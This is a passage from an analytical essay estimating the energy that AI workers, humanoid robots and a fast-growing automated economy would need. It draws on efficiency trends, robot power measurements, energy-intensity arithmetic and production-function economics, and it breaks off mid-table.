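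None of the methods in the table includes training and research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 44% of its computing to run models for customers, and at that proportion each total would be 2.3 times as large. A workforce of billions would probably need proportionally less training and research, since a company can train a model once and run any number of copies.

### How quickly the power per worker is falling

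All these figures assume roughly present-day technology. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, and at that rate a fixed amount of work would need about a tenth of the power after seven years. Chip performance per dollar has improved a little faster, by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

Software improves as well, as developers get the same quality from smaller models and operators fit more users onto each chip. Prices give a rough idea of the combined effect. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a more recent estimate of 13-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the 5- to 10-fold fall by the 49% gain in chips leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year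 for software and competition between sellers. Competition lowers prices without saving energy, so software probably reduces energy use by less than this factor.

The evidence for agents is more direct. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity to run agents with 2.6-fold growth in the raw computing power of its chips. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

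Chipmakers report much larger gains. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs a benchmark that sets a minimum speed for each agent and counts how many agents a system can serve at once. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200 at 180 tokens a second, the benchmark's fastest setting for the model tested. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gives NVIDIA's own measurements of the next system, Vera Rubin, which does up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300. Multiplying the two figures would suggest a 600-fold gain in two generations, but both are maximums. Newer systems have the largest advantage at high speeds, where older ones can serve very few users. The gain would be smaller for AI workers that could run more slowly.

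So far, greater efficiency has not reduced total power use. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even with efficiency improving 40% a year, power use would have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Buyers have used the more efficient chips to run larger models, have them reason for longer and serve more users.

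### More AI workers than people

The human workforce is a convenient unit, but the number of AI workers need not stop at 3.6 billion, because an employer gains from adding another as long as its work is worth more than it costs. An AI worker drawing 92 watts uses about $80 of electricity a year. A server and the surrounding data centre together cost about $425,000, and one worker's share of that is $3,300. Even if its work were worth only $2,000 a year, the worker would pay for itself in under two years. A great deal of work goes undone today because it isn't worth a human salary. If chips reached only 5% of their peak rate, both costs would be 20 times higher and much of that work would stay undone.

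The AI workforce could also grow quickly, since a company can copy a trained model as soon as it has the chips to run it. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expects the computers that train a model to be able to run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how much work the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could do, based on the supply of fast memory, which limits chip production. Running the most capable models nonstop, those chips could match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Running a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could match the hours of 8 billion, more than twice the human workforce. If the chips drew 100 GW, a round figure based on AI data centres roughly doubling their capacity each year, the cheaper model would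 use about 12 watts per full-time worker and the most capable models between 140 and 710 watts. These estimates compare hours of running time, and an hour from a weaker model may be worth much less than an hour from a person.

Longer-range projections are even larger. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* forecasts enough computing capacity for 72 billion digital workers in 2035, with 60 times as many GPUs as in 2026 and models 52 times as efficient. Those two factors would raise the starting figure of 6.8 million workers to only 21 billion, so the forecast must also depend on other improvements. The 360 million GPUs would draw 0.4 TW if each used as much power as today's typical chip, or 0.9 TW if each used as much as a GB300.

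Total power therefore rises if the number of AI workers grows faster than the power per worker falls. At 92 watts each, ten AI workers per human worker would need 3.3 TW, equal to the world's current electricity consumption. A hundred per human worker would need 33 TW, or 3.3 TW if efficiency also improved tenfold.

Demand for AI work could limit the size of the workforce before the supply of chips does. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well people or machines can divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. A thousand engineers can't necessarily finish in one day a project that would take one engineer a thousand days. Li and Bye also see a possible glut of agents if customers don't find enough work for them. Energy use would then be lower than an estimate based on the number of chips, because operators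 can switch off idle machines.

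## How much energy would robots need to do the world's physical work?

Robots doing the work of two billion manual workers would draw about 0.5 TW of electricity, somewhat more than the 0.3 TW estimated above for computing to run an AI workforce as large as the human one. This assumes humanoid robots that draw 1 kW each and run nearly around the clock, so that one robot replaces four full-time workers. Ten billion such robots would draw 10 TW, three times the world's present electricity consumption.

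There is less evidence on robots' energy demand than on computing's, because few humanoid robots are at work yet. Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in September 2026, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).

### Where a humanoid's energy goes

A humanoid uses power even when it stands still. Its motors keep its joints from folding under gravity, and a motor holding a joint in place does no mechanical work, so all its power turns into heat. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a 31 kg robot that can walk on flat feet or turn them on edge to use them as wheels. Standing still, it drew 74 watts, of which 0.4 watts was mechanical power. The rest went to the motors' holding current, the computer, communications and control electronics.

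Movement adds losses in the motors and gears. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (Deniz, Vega and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 900 arm movements on the G1, a child-sized humanoid. The whole robot drew 135 watts at rest, and moving one arm changed that by between −5 and +27 watts. Power fell when the arm ended up in a posture that put less load on its motors. In a separate set of test movements, 42% of the arm's power became heat in the motor windings, 38% went to friction that rises with speed, and only 10% became mechanical work. Winding heat grows with the square of the force a joint exerts, so doubling the load roughly quadruples that loss.

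Walking usually takes more power than moving an arm. A legged robot in *Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* (2023) drew 175 watts on standby and another 403 watts while walking back and forth across a laboratory.

The share of energy that goes to computing varies from robot to robot. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025) reviewed 79 studies, of which 68% named motors as the main energy user and 14% named computing. Humanoids that run large AI models on board probably use a larger share for computing, and *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists GPUs alongside motors as their dominant loads. *Offload or Overload* (2026) estimates that a light one-armed robot, whose motors and sensors draw only 30 watts, would run several hours longer on its 216 Wh battery if a remote server did the heavy computing. The estimates for the AI workforce already include the server's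 electricity.

### Cost of transport

Engineers compare the efficiency of walking, rolling and driving by the cost of transport, which is the energy used per unit of weight and distance:

cost of transport = power ÷ (weight × speed)

Weight here is a force, in newtons, so the result has no unit. At a cost of transport of 1, moving something a metre along the ground takes as much energy as lifting it a metre.

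A walking person's cost of transport is about 0.3, counting all the energy the body uses. *Bipedal locomotion using variable stiffness actuation* (2017) describes 0.34 as within the human range. In *LEVA*, Arnold, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) collected figures for load-carrying robots from papers and data sheets, and measured their own robot, which has four legs with a wheel at the end of each.

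| | Cost of transport | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled warehouse robot | 0.02 fully loaded, 0.08 with 70 kg | Arnold and colleagues, estimated |
| LEVA, rolling | 0.15–0.23 | Arnold and colleagues, measured |
| Person, walking | about 0.3 | |
| X2-N, on wheels | 0.32–0.67 | Ning and colleagues, measured |
| Tracked carrier | 0.52 | Arnold and colleagues, estimated |
| Barry, an electric four-legged robot | 0.7 | Arnold and colleagues, from an earlier paper |
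| X2-N, walking | 1.0–1.7 | Ning and colleagues, measured |
| BigDog, a hydraulic four-legged robot from 2008 | 15 | Arnold and colleagues, from an earlier paper |

Some of the collected figures leave out the energy used for computing, which makes those robots look more efficient than they are. Holding a posture also takes energy. LEVA's cost of transport was 0.23 when motors held up its legs and 0.15 when the legs rested on mechanical stops.

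X2-N's power readings are more reliable than its reported cost of transport when walking. It drew 173 watts at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, which would give a cost of transport of 0.57 if it actually moved at that speed, but Ning and colleagues report 1.65. They estimated distance from the robot's motion sensor, so either the robot covered much less ground than commanded or the sensor undercounted the distance. The robot still drew less power on wheels, using 111 watts at the same commanded speed.

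Older comparisons often use a mechanical cost of transport, which counts the work done at the joints but not the losses in motors or muscles. *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) gives a value of 0.05 for people and 1.6 for Honda's Asimo, an early humanoid robot. People walk efficiently partly because their tendons store and return energy, and partly because of how they shift their weight between legs.

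Better training can give robots some of the same energy savings without new hardware. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) began training a simulated G1 humanoid with gravity tilted, as if it were walking downhill, then gradually removed the tilt. Its mechanical energy use fell by 7% to 15%. On the real robot, energy use when walking forward fell by 16% when the training also drew on recordings of human walking. Without the recordings it fell by 4.5%, which was within the variation between trials.

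### What the humanoids of 2025 and 2026 draw

Manufacturers rarely publish a robot's average power, but dividing its battery capacity by its running time gives an estimate. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* lists a capacity of 2.3 kWh and a running time of five hours "at peak performance" for the Figure 03, which implies an average of 460 watts. If the robot walked for all five hours at the 1.2 metres per second listed in nextpit's *Figure 03*, its cost of transport would be about 0.65.

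Tesla's engineers put the Optimus battery at about 2.5 kWh in an interview covered by 凤凰网's *特斯拉Optimus上岗，为CyberCab无人车充电* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 2022 prototype used 100 watts sitting and 500 watts walking briskly, according to Tesla figures reported by Teslarati. Boston Dynamics' *atlas spec sheet* (2026) gives running times for Atlas but no battery capacity. *Fauna Sprout* (2026) gives a running time for Sprout, a small robot for developers, but doesn't specify which of the robot's two battery options it applies to.

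| Robot | Mass | Battery | Running time | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 60 kg | 2.3 kWh | 5 h | 460 W | Maker's specification |
| Optimus, 2022 prototype | | 2.3 kWh | | 100 W sitting, 500 W walking | Maker's specification |
| Atlas | 90 kg | | 4 h, or 2 h with heavy lifting | | Maker's specification |
| Sprout | 23 kg | 0.23 or 0.47 kWh | 3–3.5 h | 67–156 W | Maker's specification |
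| X2-N | 31 kg | | | 74 W standing, 128–173 W walking | Measured |
| Unitree G1 | about 35 kg | | | 135 W standing | Measured |

The measured robots are all small, and nobody in this group has published measurements of a full-sized humanoid doing a shift of factory work. Heavy lifting halves Atlas's battery life, and so doubles its average power, which suggests that factory work could take much more power than walking.

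### What a manual worker uses

A person's body uses about 100 watts at rest and roughly 300 watts during fairly heavy physical work. Muscles turn 20% to 25% of the extra 200 watts into mechanical work, or 40 to 50 watts. Over an eight-hour day that is at most 0.4 kWh, or 4 cents' worth of electricity. In simulations for *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025), human muscles were on average 3.3 times as efficient as a robot's motors making the same movements. The gap was widest for jumping, squatting and walking in place, and small for clapping. But the simulations left out contact forces, so they are weak evidence about lifting or carrying.

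Supplying a worker's food and getting them to work can take far more energy than their body uses. The extra 200 watts adds up to 1.6 kWh of food a day, and in rich countries growing, processing, delivering and cooking food takes perhaps seven to ten times the energy it contains. At seven times, the extra food takes 11 kWh. A 30 km round trip to work takes about 19 kWh of fuel in a petrol car, or about 5 kWh of electricity in an electric car.

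As with a programmer replaced by an AI, replacing a worker with a robot saves only part of this energy. It saves the energy used for extra food if the former worker becomes less active and eats less, but kitchens and refrigerators would run anyway. It also saves the energy used for commuting, unless the person drives somewhere else instead. Employers might also light their buildings less and heat them less, since Boston Dynamics lists an operating range of −20 to 40 °C for its Atlas robot.

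A robot drawing 1 kW uses 8 kWh of electricity in an eight-hour shift. Generating that electricity in fossil-fuelled plants takes about 24 kWh of fuel. Replacing someone who drives to work in a rich country could save up to 30 kWh, so total energy use might fall slightly, but replacing a farm worker who walks to the field would save a few kilowatt-hours at most. For the world as a whole, it is safer to treat nearly all of the robots' consumption as additional.

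### From one robot to ten billion

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Its underlying model assumes that a robot draws about 1 kW and replaces four full-time workers. A robot that never stopped would cover the hours of 4.4 full-time jobs, but charging takes up some of that time. Figure 03 needs at least 1.15 hours on its 2 kW charger after five hours of work, which leaves time for at most 3.6 jobs. Atlas can swap its own battery in three minutes, so it would lose almost no working time.

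Suppose that two billion of the world's 3.6 billion workers do mainly physical jobs. Replacing them would take 500 million robots and 0.5 TW.

| Average power per robot | 500 million robots | 1 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 W, like a small humanoid walking | 0.08 TW | 0.15 TW | 1.5 TW |
| 460 W, as implied for Figure 03 | 0.23 TW | 0.46 TW | 4.6 TW |
| 1 kW, Binder's assumption | 0.5 TW | 1 TW | 10 TW |

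At four jobs per robot, a billion robots would do the work of four billion people, more than the whole human workforce, and ten billion would do the work of 40 billion. The assumed 1 kW per robot looks somewhat high compared with the published figures, but it allows for charging losses and heavier work. The number of jobs per robot is at least as uncertain. If robots worked at half human speed, replacing the same two billion workers would take a billion robots and 1 TW.

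The cost of electricity would hardly affect the decision to use robots. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1 kW robot costs 10 cents an hour to power, while the worker in Binder's comparison costs $30 an hour.

### Arms, trucks and excavators

Humanoids are convenient for this calculation because they replace people one for one, but they would probably be a minority of the machines. Binder expects most robots in an automated economy to be factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and movable platforms fitted with arms. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they lacked the ability to see and to decide what to do, which AI could supply. Factories could also redesign tasks that need hands today only because people have always done them.

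For many jobs, fixed arms and wheeled robots would use less energy than humanoids. An arm bolted to the floor doesn't need to balance or carry a battery, and brakes can hold its joints while it waits. Wheels save even more energy for moving goods. Figure 03, a humanoid, can carry 20 kg, so moving a tonne of boxes one kilometre would take it 50 trips and about 5.3 kWh, ignoring the walks back and any extra power for the load. The wheeled warehouse robot, carrying 600 kg at a time, would need about 0.07 kWh.

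Vehicles and heavy machinery could use more energy than all the humanoids combined. A 20-tonne excavator burns about 15 litres of diesel an hour, equivalent to 150 kW, and a heavy truck on a motorway uses about 240 kW. Putting a 1 kW humanoid in the driver's seat would add less than 1% to either, and building the controls into the vehicle would avoid even that. Their total energy use depends on how much material the economy digs up and hauls.

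Oil now supplies 6.4 TW. If about half of that goes to freight and heavy machinery, and electric versions need a third as much energy, the same work would take roughly 1 TW. Ten times as much digging and hauling would take 10 TW, which is as much as ten billion humanoid robots would use.

### The energy to build a robot

A humanoid robot contains much the same materials as a car, which takes very roughly 70 megajoules per kilogram to make. The robot has more aluminium, motors, batteries and electronics for its weight, so 200 megajoules per kilogram is a reasonable guess, though it could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Building a 60 kg robot would then take 12 gigajoules, or 3,300 kWh. At 1 kW, the robot would use that much energy in about four and a half months. Over five years it would use 44,000 kWh, 13 times the energy needed to build it.

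The comparison is less favourable if robots wear out quickly. Building a robot that lasted one year would take 38% as much energy as running it. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists durability among the reasons for the delay, and Lambert had earlier reported that the hands break. Replacing a hand takes much less energy than replacing the whole robot, so modular designs such as Atlas would reduce the effect.

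Over a robot's life, making its batteries may take more energy than making the rest of it. A 2.3 kWh pack that lasts 2,000 full charges delivers 4,600 kWh, and making it takes around 700 kWh, or 15% of that. A robot drawing 1 kW around the clock would wear out nine or ten packs in five years. Making the robot and its batteries would then take about 9,000 kWh, a fifth of what the robot uses in that time. Longer-lasting cells would reduce the energy needed to make batteries, and machines that run from a cable would avoid it.

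If the robot fleet doubled every year, building the new robots would take about a quarter as much energy as running the existing ones. That estimate excludes replacement batteries and the energy needed to expand the mines and factories that supply the parts.

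## Does a much larger economy have to use much more energy?

An economy growing by 30% a year would almost certainly use far more energy within a decade. Worldwide, energy use per unit of output has been falling by less than 2% a year, and it would have to fall by 23% a year to offset 30% growth. AI could speed up the fall, but a fast-growing automated economy would also make more metal, machinery and buildings, which tend to take more energy than services of the same value.

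### Output times intensity

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of output, so

energy use = output × energy intensity

The growth rate of energy use is therefore the growth rate of output plus the growth rate of energy intensity, which is usually negative. Adding the rates is exact for continuous growth and close enough for small yearly percentages. At 30% a year, multiplying the yearly growth factors is safer.

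From 2010 to 2023 the world economy grew by 3.1% a year and its energy supply by 1.4%, according to ESMAP's *Energy Efficiency*, a chapter of a 2026 report on progress towards the UN's energy goals. Output rose by 49% over the period and energy supply by 19%, so the energy supplied per unit of output fell by a fifth, or 1.7% a year, compared with 1.2% a year between 1990 and 2010.

Relative decoupling means that energy use grows more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling means that energy use falls while output grows. The world as a whole has achieved only relative decoupling, but ESMAP lists the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Japan and the United States as having cut their energy supply between 2010 and 2023. The United Kingdom did best, with energy intensity falling by 4% a year and energy supply by 2.5%, which implies economic growth of only about 1.6% a year.

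These countries are a doubtful guide to what the whole world could do. A country can lower its own energy intensity by importing steel and machinery instead of using energy to make them, but the world as a whole can't. Switching from coal to wind and solar also makes primary energy use look lower.

Suppose output grows by 30% a year for ten years, reaching 13.8 times its present level, and energy use starts at 19 TW.

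| Yearly fall in intensity | Yearly growth in energy use | Energy use after ten years | Multiple of today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 260 TW | 13.8 |
| 1.7%, the rate of 2010–23 | 28% | 220 TW | 11.6 |
| 8.5%, five times that rate | 19% | 110 TW | 5.7 |
| 23% | 0% | 19 TW | 1 |

If energy intensity fell by 8.5% a year, energy use would shrink by almost 6% a year at today's economic growth of about 3%. At 30% growth, the same fall in intensity would delay reaching 220 TW by only about four years. Keeping energy use flat for the decade at 30% growth would require intensity to fall from 3.76 megajoules (MJ) per dollar, the world average in 2023, to about 0.27. The least energy-intensive large economies, including the United Kingdom and Germany, use around 1.9 MJ per dollar.

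*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) uses a similar accounting identity to calculate how much growth the historical gains in productivity could support, and gets 1.2% a year for the economy and population together.

An 8.5% yearly fall in energy intensity would also be much faster than recent declines. It would cut intensity by 59% in ten years, whereas intensity fell by about 30% over the past 25 years, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026). The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) reports average improvements of about 2% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 1.3% since, with an estimated 1.8% in 2025. Nearly 200 governments agreed in 2023 to aim for 4% a year by 2030.

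### How AI could lower intensity

AI can save energy by running existing equipment more efficiently. Altiorem's *Energy and AI*, a summary of an IEA report, gives fuel savings of 2–10% from AI-assisted driving and 10–20% from autonomous trucks. Widespread use could save over 1.5 EJ a year in road freight by 2035, which is about 4% of freight's energy demand but only about 0.25% of the world's present energy use. Enlit World reports IEA findings that proven AI applications could cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points.

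Most savings of this kind happen once, while growth compounds. If AI cut energy use by 10% across the whole economy, growth of 30% a year would cancel the saving in about five months. A complete switch away from burning fuel could avoid all the energy that fossil fuels lose in combustion and cut energy use from 19 TW to about 8 TW, but at the same growth rate it would return to 19 TW in just over three years.

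A more lasting way to lower intensity is to produce things that need little material. Engineers can test a design in simulation and build fewer prototypes, and a video call can replace a flight. Cognitive work also takes little energy per dollar it earns. An AI worker drawing 92 watts, the brain-based estimate above, uses 2.9 gigajoules of electricity a year. If its work sells for $20,000, that is 0.15 MJ per dollar, a small fraction of the world average. An economy could grow much larger at that intensity if people mainly wanted more software, advice and entertainment. But if competition drove the price down to $2,000, the intensity would be ten times as high, even though the machine did the same work with the same amount of electricity.

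### The rebound effect

Efficiency also makes energy services cheaper, and people respond by using more of them. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that disappears in this way:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If the rebound is 100%, greater efficiency doesn't reduce energy use, and if it is above 100%, energy use rises. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a model in which every sector becomes 5% more efficient. Energy use falls by 3.5% in the short run, a rebound of 30%, and by 2.5% in the long run, a rebound of 50%.

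*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, applies the rebound effect to AI. The rebound is direct when people use an AI system more because it has become more efficient, and indirect when they spend the time or money they save on something else that takes energy, such as travel. Economy-wide effects follow as other industries adjust. For example, Meta reported that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses.

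The world's data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 even though energy per AI task was falling quickly, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports a 50% rise for AI-focused data centres. People used AI more partly because it had become more capable, and some of that extra use would have happened even with less efficient chips, so these figures alone don't show a rebound well above 100%.

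The size of the direct rebound probably depends on what limits the supply of AI. If electricity is 12% of the cost of running a model, halving the energy per token lowers the total cost by 6%. Even if use rose by 1% for each 1% fall in cost, the rebound would be about 6%. But a company with chips waiting for a grid connection would use all the power it saved to run more of them, so the rebound would be 100%.

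Investment could raise energy use by more than either effect. Five large technology companies spent over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026. If AI and robots made factories cheaper to run, owners would have reason to build more, however efficiently each one used energy.

### Two attempts to model AI's effect

*Watts and Bots* (Harding and Moreno-Cruz, 2024) estimates how much more energy the United States would use if AI made its industries more productive. It combines expert ratings of how far AI could help with 19,265 work tasks into a score for each of 55 industries. Following an earlier economic study, it assumes that firms would automate 23% of the tasks exposed to AI and save 27% of the labour cost on each. It also assumes that each industry's energy use would rise in proportion to its output. The estimated increase is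 28 petajoules a year, or 0.03% of US energy use.

The result is small because the method allows only a small, one-time gain in output. Even if AI did all the exposed tasks at no cost, the same formula would give about 450 petajoules, or half a percent of US energy use. Harding and Moreno-Cruz also held the mix of industries fixed and ignored efficiency gains from AI. They intended their estimate (7.8 TWh) to cover the whole economy's response to AI, but the world's data centres added about nine times that much electricity demand in 2025.

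*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) adds an AI computing sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates energy, the economy, land use and climate over decades. The sector's electricity use equals the number of operations times the energy per operation, which is a version of the intensity identity. In the baseline scenario, a 1% rise in income raises demand for AI computing by 2.5%, a 1% rise in price lowers it by 0.7%, and the energy per operation does not fall. US data centres running AI then use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10% of the country's electricity.

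The response to income matters most. Replacing the baseline value of 2.5% with values from 1.6% to 3.5% puts demand in 2050 between 56% below the baseline and 146% above it, or about 370 to 2,000 TWh. Varying the response to price from 0.2% to 1.2% changes demand by no more than 5%. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* takes this as a sign that price-based policies would have little effect on demand. I doubt the test can show this, because the response to price was an assumption, and changing it would make little difference in any model where the price of computing barely moved.

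Efficiency improves in two further scenarios. If computing performance per unit of energy doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity demand falls to levels that the study calls implausibly low. With slower improvement, income growth outweighs the efficiency gains much sooner. Growth in demand can also outpace efficiency gains later, once a period of rapid improvement ends.

The baseline total is too low to describe a world transformed by AI. If energy per operation stays constant, a doubling of electricity use between 2030 and 2050 means that computing only doubles too. Since 2022, the world's AI computing capacity has more than tripled every year.

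If the baseline's income response held under explosive growth, which is far beyond the conditions it was meant for, output growth of 30% a year would raise demand for computing by 93% a year. Even if chips kept becoming 40% more efficient each year, the electricity used for computing would grow by 38% a year. Because this is faster than the economy would grow, it would push average intensity up.

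### A shift towards heavy industry

Today's average energy intensity comes from an economy that mainly serves consumers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that doubles every year has to add as much plant and machinery each year as it already owns, so a much larger share of its output has to be capital goods.

Binder's model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the mix of industries that would grow fastest if machines replaced workers but production otherwise used today's US methods.

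| Sector | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These six sectors' share of output rises from a tenth to more than three-fifths. The exact shares are unreliable because they use today's prices, which would change as the economy shifted, but the increase is clear.

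Metals are an example of why the shift matters for energy. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 MWh of electricity per tonne, or 54 MJ per kilogram. At $3 a kilogram, that is 18 MJ per dollar, nearly five times the world's average intensity. If all primary metals took that much energy per dollar, their larger share would add about 1.1 MJ to the average energy used per dollar of output. The comparison with the world average is rough, since sector shares count sales between firms and GDP doesn't.

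Firms that replaced their workers could also stop buying things they need only because they employ people. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* mentions offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems. Doing without these would save some energy, but many of them are services that use little energy per dollar, so the economy's energy use per dollar could rise even as the energy needed to make each machine fell.

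Other changes would push intensity down. Homes and private cars use a great deal of energy, and they would make up a smaller part of a fast-growing industrial economy. Energy production is already a large sector, so its share of output wouldn't have to multiply as machinery's would. But recent experience suggests that industry-led growth makes intensity harder to reduce. Industry accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in the world's final energy demand since 2019, according to the IEA, and the yearly improvement in industry's energy intensity fell from almost 2% to under 0.5%.

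### Why GDP is a poor measure of such an economy

GDP adds up goods and services at their prices, so it becomes hard to interpret when some prices collapse. For example, suppose an economy produces $90 worth of personal services and ten machines at $1 each. Automation then raises machine output 100-fold and cuts the price of a machine to one cent, while services stay the same. Total spending is $100 both before and after. Output has grown 10.9-fold at the old prices but only 11% at the new prices. US statisticians take the geometric mean of the two measures for neighbouring years, which would give about 3.5-fold growth here.

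The identity holds with any of these figures, but intensity depends on which prices are used. Suppose services and machine-making each used half of the energy at the start, and neither became more efficient. Energy use would rise about 50-fold, and intensity would rise 4.6-fold at the old prices and 45-fold at the new ones, even though making each machine would take as much energy as before. Past rates of decline in energy per dollar are therefore a weak basis for predicting the energy use of such an economy.

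Binder tracks physical output for this reason, and argues that it is also a better guide to military power and material abundance. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy production as "probably the best single proxy" for the economy's size, because everything takes energy to produce. In *China is killing the US on energy*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point about computing. A data centre full of brilliant AI workers would enter GDP as purchases of chips and power and sales of cheap tokens, and if it replaced well-paid people, GDP in current dollars might fall. Patel's guest, the solar entrepreneur Casey Handmer, compares this with oil, which Handmer estimates costs about a hundredth as much per unit of energy as the cheapest food. Valuing oil by its price hides how much more work engines do than muscles.

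Energy is also a flawed measure of an economy's size. It works well in Binder's model because the model holds technology fixed, so twice as many machines always take twice as much energy to make. If chips became ten times as efficient, an economy could do ten times as much computing on the same power, and a measure based on energy would show no growth. If energy use defines the size of an economy, a larger economy uses more energy by definition. To find out whether growth requires more energy, one has to count what the economy produces, in tonnes of steel, numbers of robots or hours of AI work, and then estimate the energy each takes.

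## Can energy hold back growth when it is a small share of costs?

Energy could hold back growth even though it makes up only a few percent of costs. A small cost share means that small changes in energy supply would have little effect on output today, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the rest of the economy grew a hundredfold while the energy supply stayed the same. In a simple model, output could then grow without limit, stop at 20 times its present level, or barely double, depending on how easily other inputs can replace energy. But automated industry could probably build power supplies too, in which case an energy shortage would slow growth without stopping it.

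### The small-share argument

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the world's electricity costs about $2.9 trillion a year, or 2.5% of world output. Fuel for vehicles, furnaces and boilers adds to that cost, so 5% is a convenient round figure for energy's share. The estimate from token prices put electricity's share of the cost of running an AI model at 12%.

Economists who expect energy to matter little can appeal to a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In a competitive economy,

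change in output (%) = producer's sales as a share of GDP × change in its productivity (%)

In *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, Baqaee (2025) gives the example of oil producers whose sales equal 2% of GDP. If they become 1% less efficient, total output falls by 0.02%, however complicated the supply chains are. Firms buy each input until the last dollar spent on it adds only a dollar of output, so the price measures what a little more of the input is worth.

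The same reasoning applies to the quantity of an input. If energy is 5% of costs, losing 10% of it lowers output by about 0.5%. If every other input grew by 30% in a year and energy didn't grow at all, output would still grow by about 28.5%.

### Why the theorem fails for large changes

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares electricity production with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that an equal loss of productivity in either would do equal damage to the economy. But a large loss would do more damage in electricity, because shoppers can go to another shop while a factory can't run without power.

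The difference depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily production can replace one input with another. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements. If one becomes scarce, its price rises proportionally more than its quantity falls, so its share of costs goes up. The theorem still holds at each moment, but the share it applies to is larger than before.

Oil sales rose from 2% of world output in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so the same loss of supply did four times as much damage by then. The average of the two shares is 5%, which suggests that using the 1972 share alone understates the total damage by a factor of about 2.5. Similarly, Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the damage from the 1970s oil shocks rises from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output when they allow for the rising share. Even the larger figure is modest, but the world lost only a small part of its oil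 supply in those years.

Shares stay constant only when the elasticity is exactly 1, which Baqaee and Farhi describe as a knife-edge case. This is the Cobb–Douglas production function, which many growth models use because it keeps the mathematics simple. With it, the theorem holds for changes of any size.

They also find that complementarity shrinks the benefit when one sector improves faster than the rest, because spending shifts towards the slow sectors. They calculate that this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, took 20 percentage points off total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014. If automation made almost everything else abundant, energy could become the slow sector.

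### What a fixed energy supply would do

The standard way to study this is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [aE^ρ + (1−a)X^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here Y is output, E is energy and X is all other inputs combined, and all three are set to 1 today. The weight a is energy's present cost share, assumed to be 5%, and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose E stays at 1 while X grows without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the term with X shrinks towards zero, so output approaches a maximum of a^(1/ρ). At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the maximum is 1/0.05, or 20 times today's output. At σ = 0.2, ρ is −4 and the maximum is the fourth root of 20, or about 2.1 times today's output. At σ = 1, the function becomes E^0.05 × X^0.95, which has no maximum.

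Energy's cost share is its term divided by the sum of both terms, aE^ρ ÷ [aE^ρ + (1−a)X^ρ]. The table gives output as a multiple of today's, with energy's share in brackets.

| Other inputs, as a multiple of today's | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 (5%) | 1.9 (10%) | 1.7 (46%) |
| 10 | 8.9 (5%) | 6.9 (34%) | 2.1 (99.8%) |
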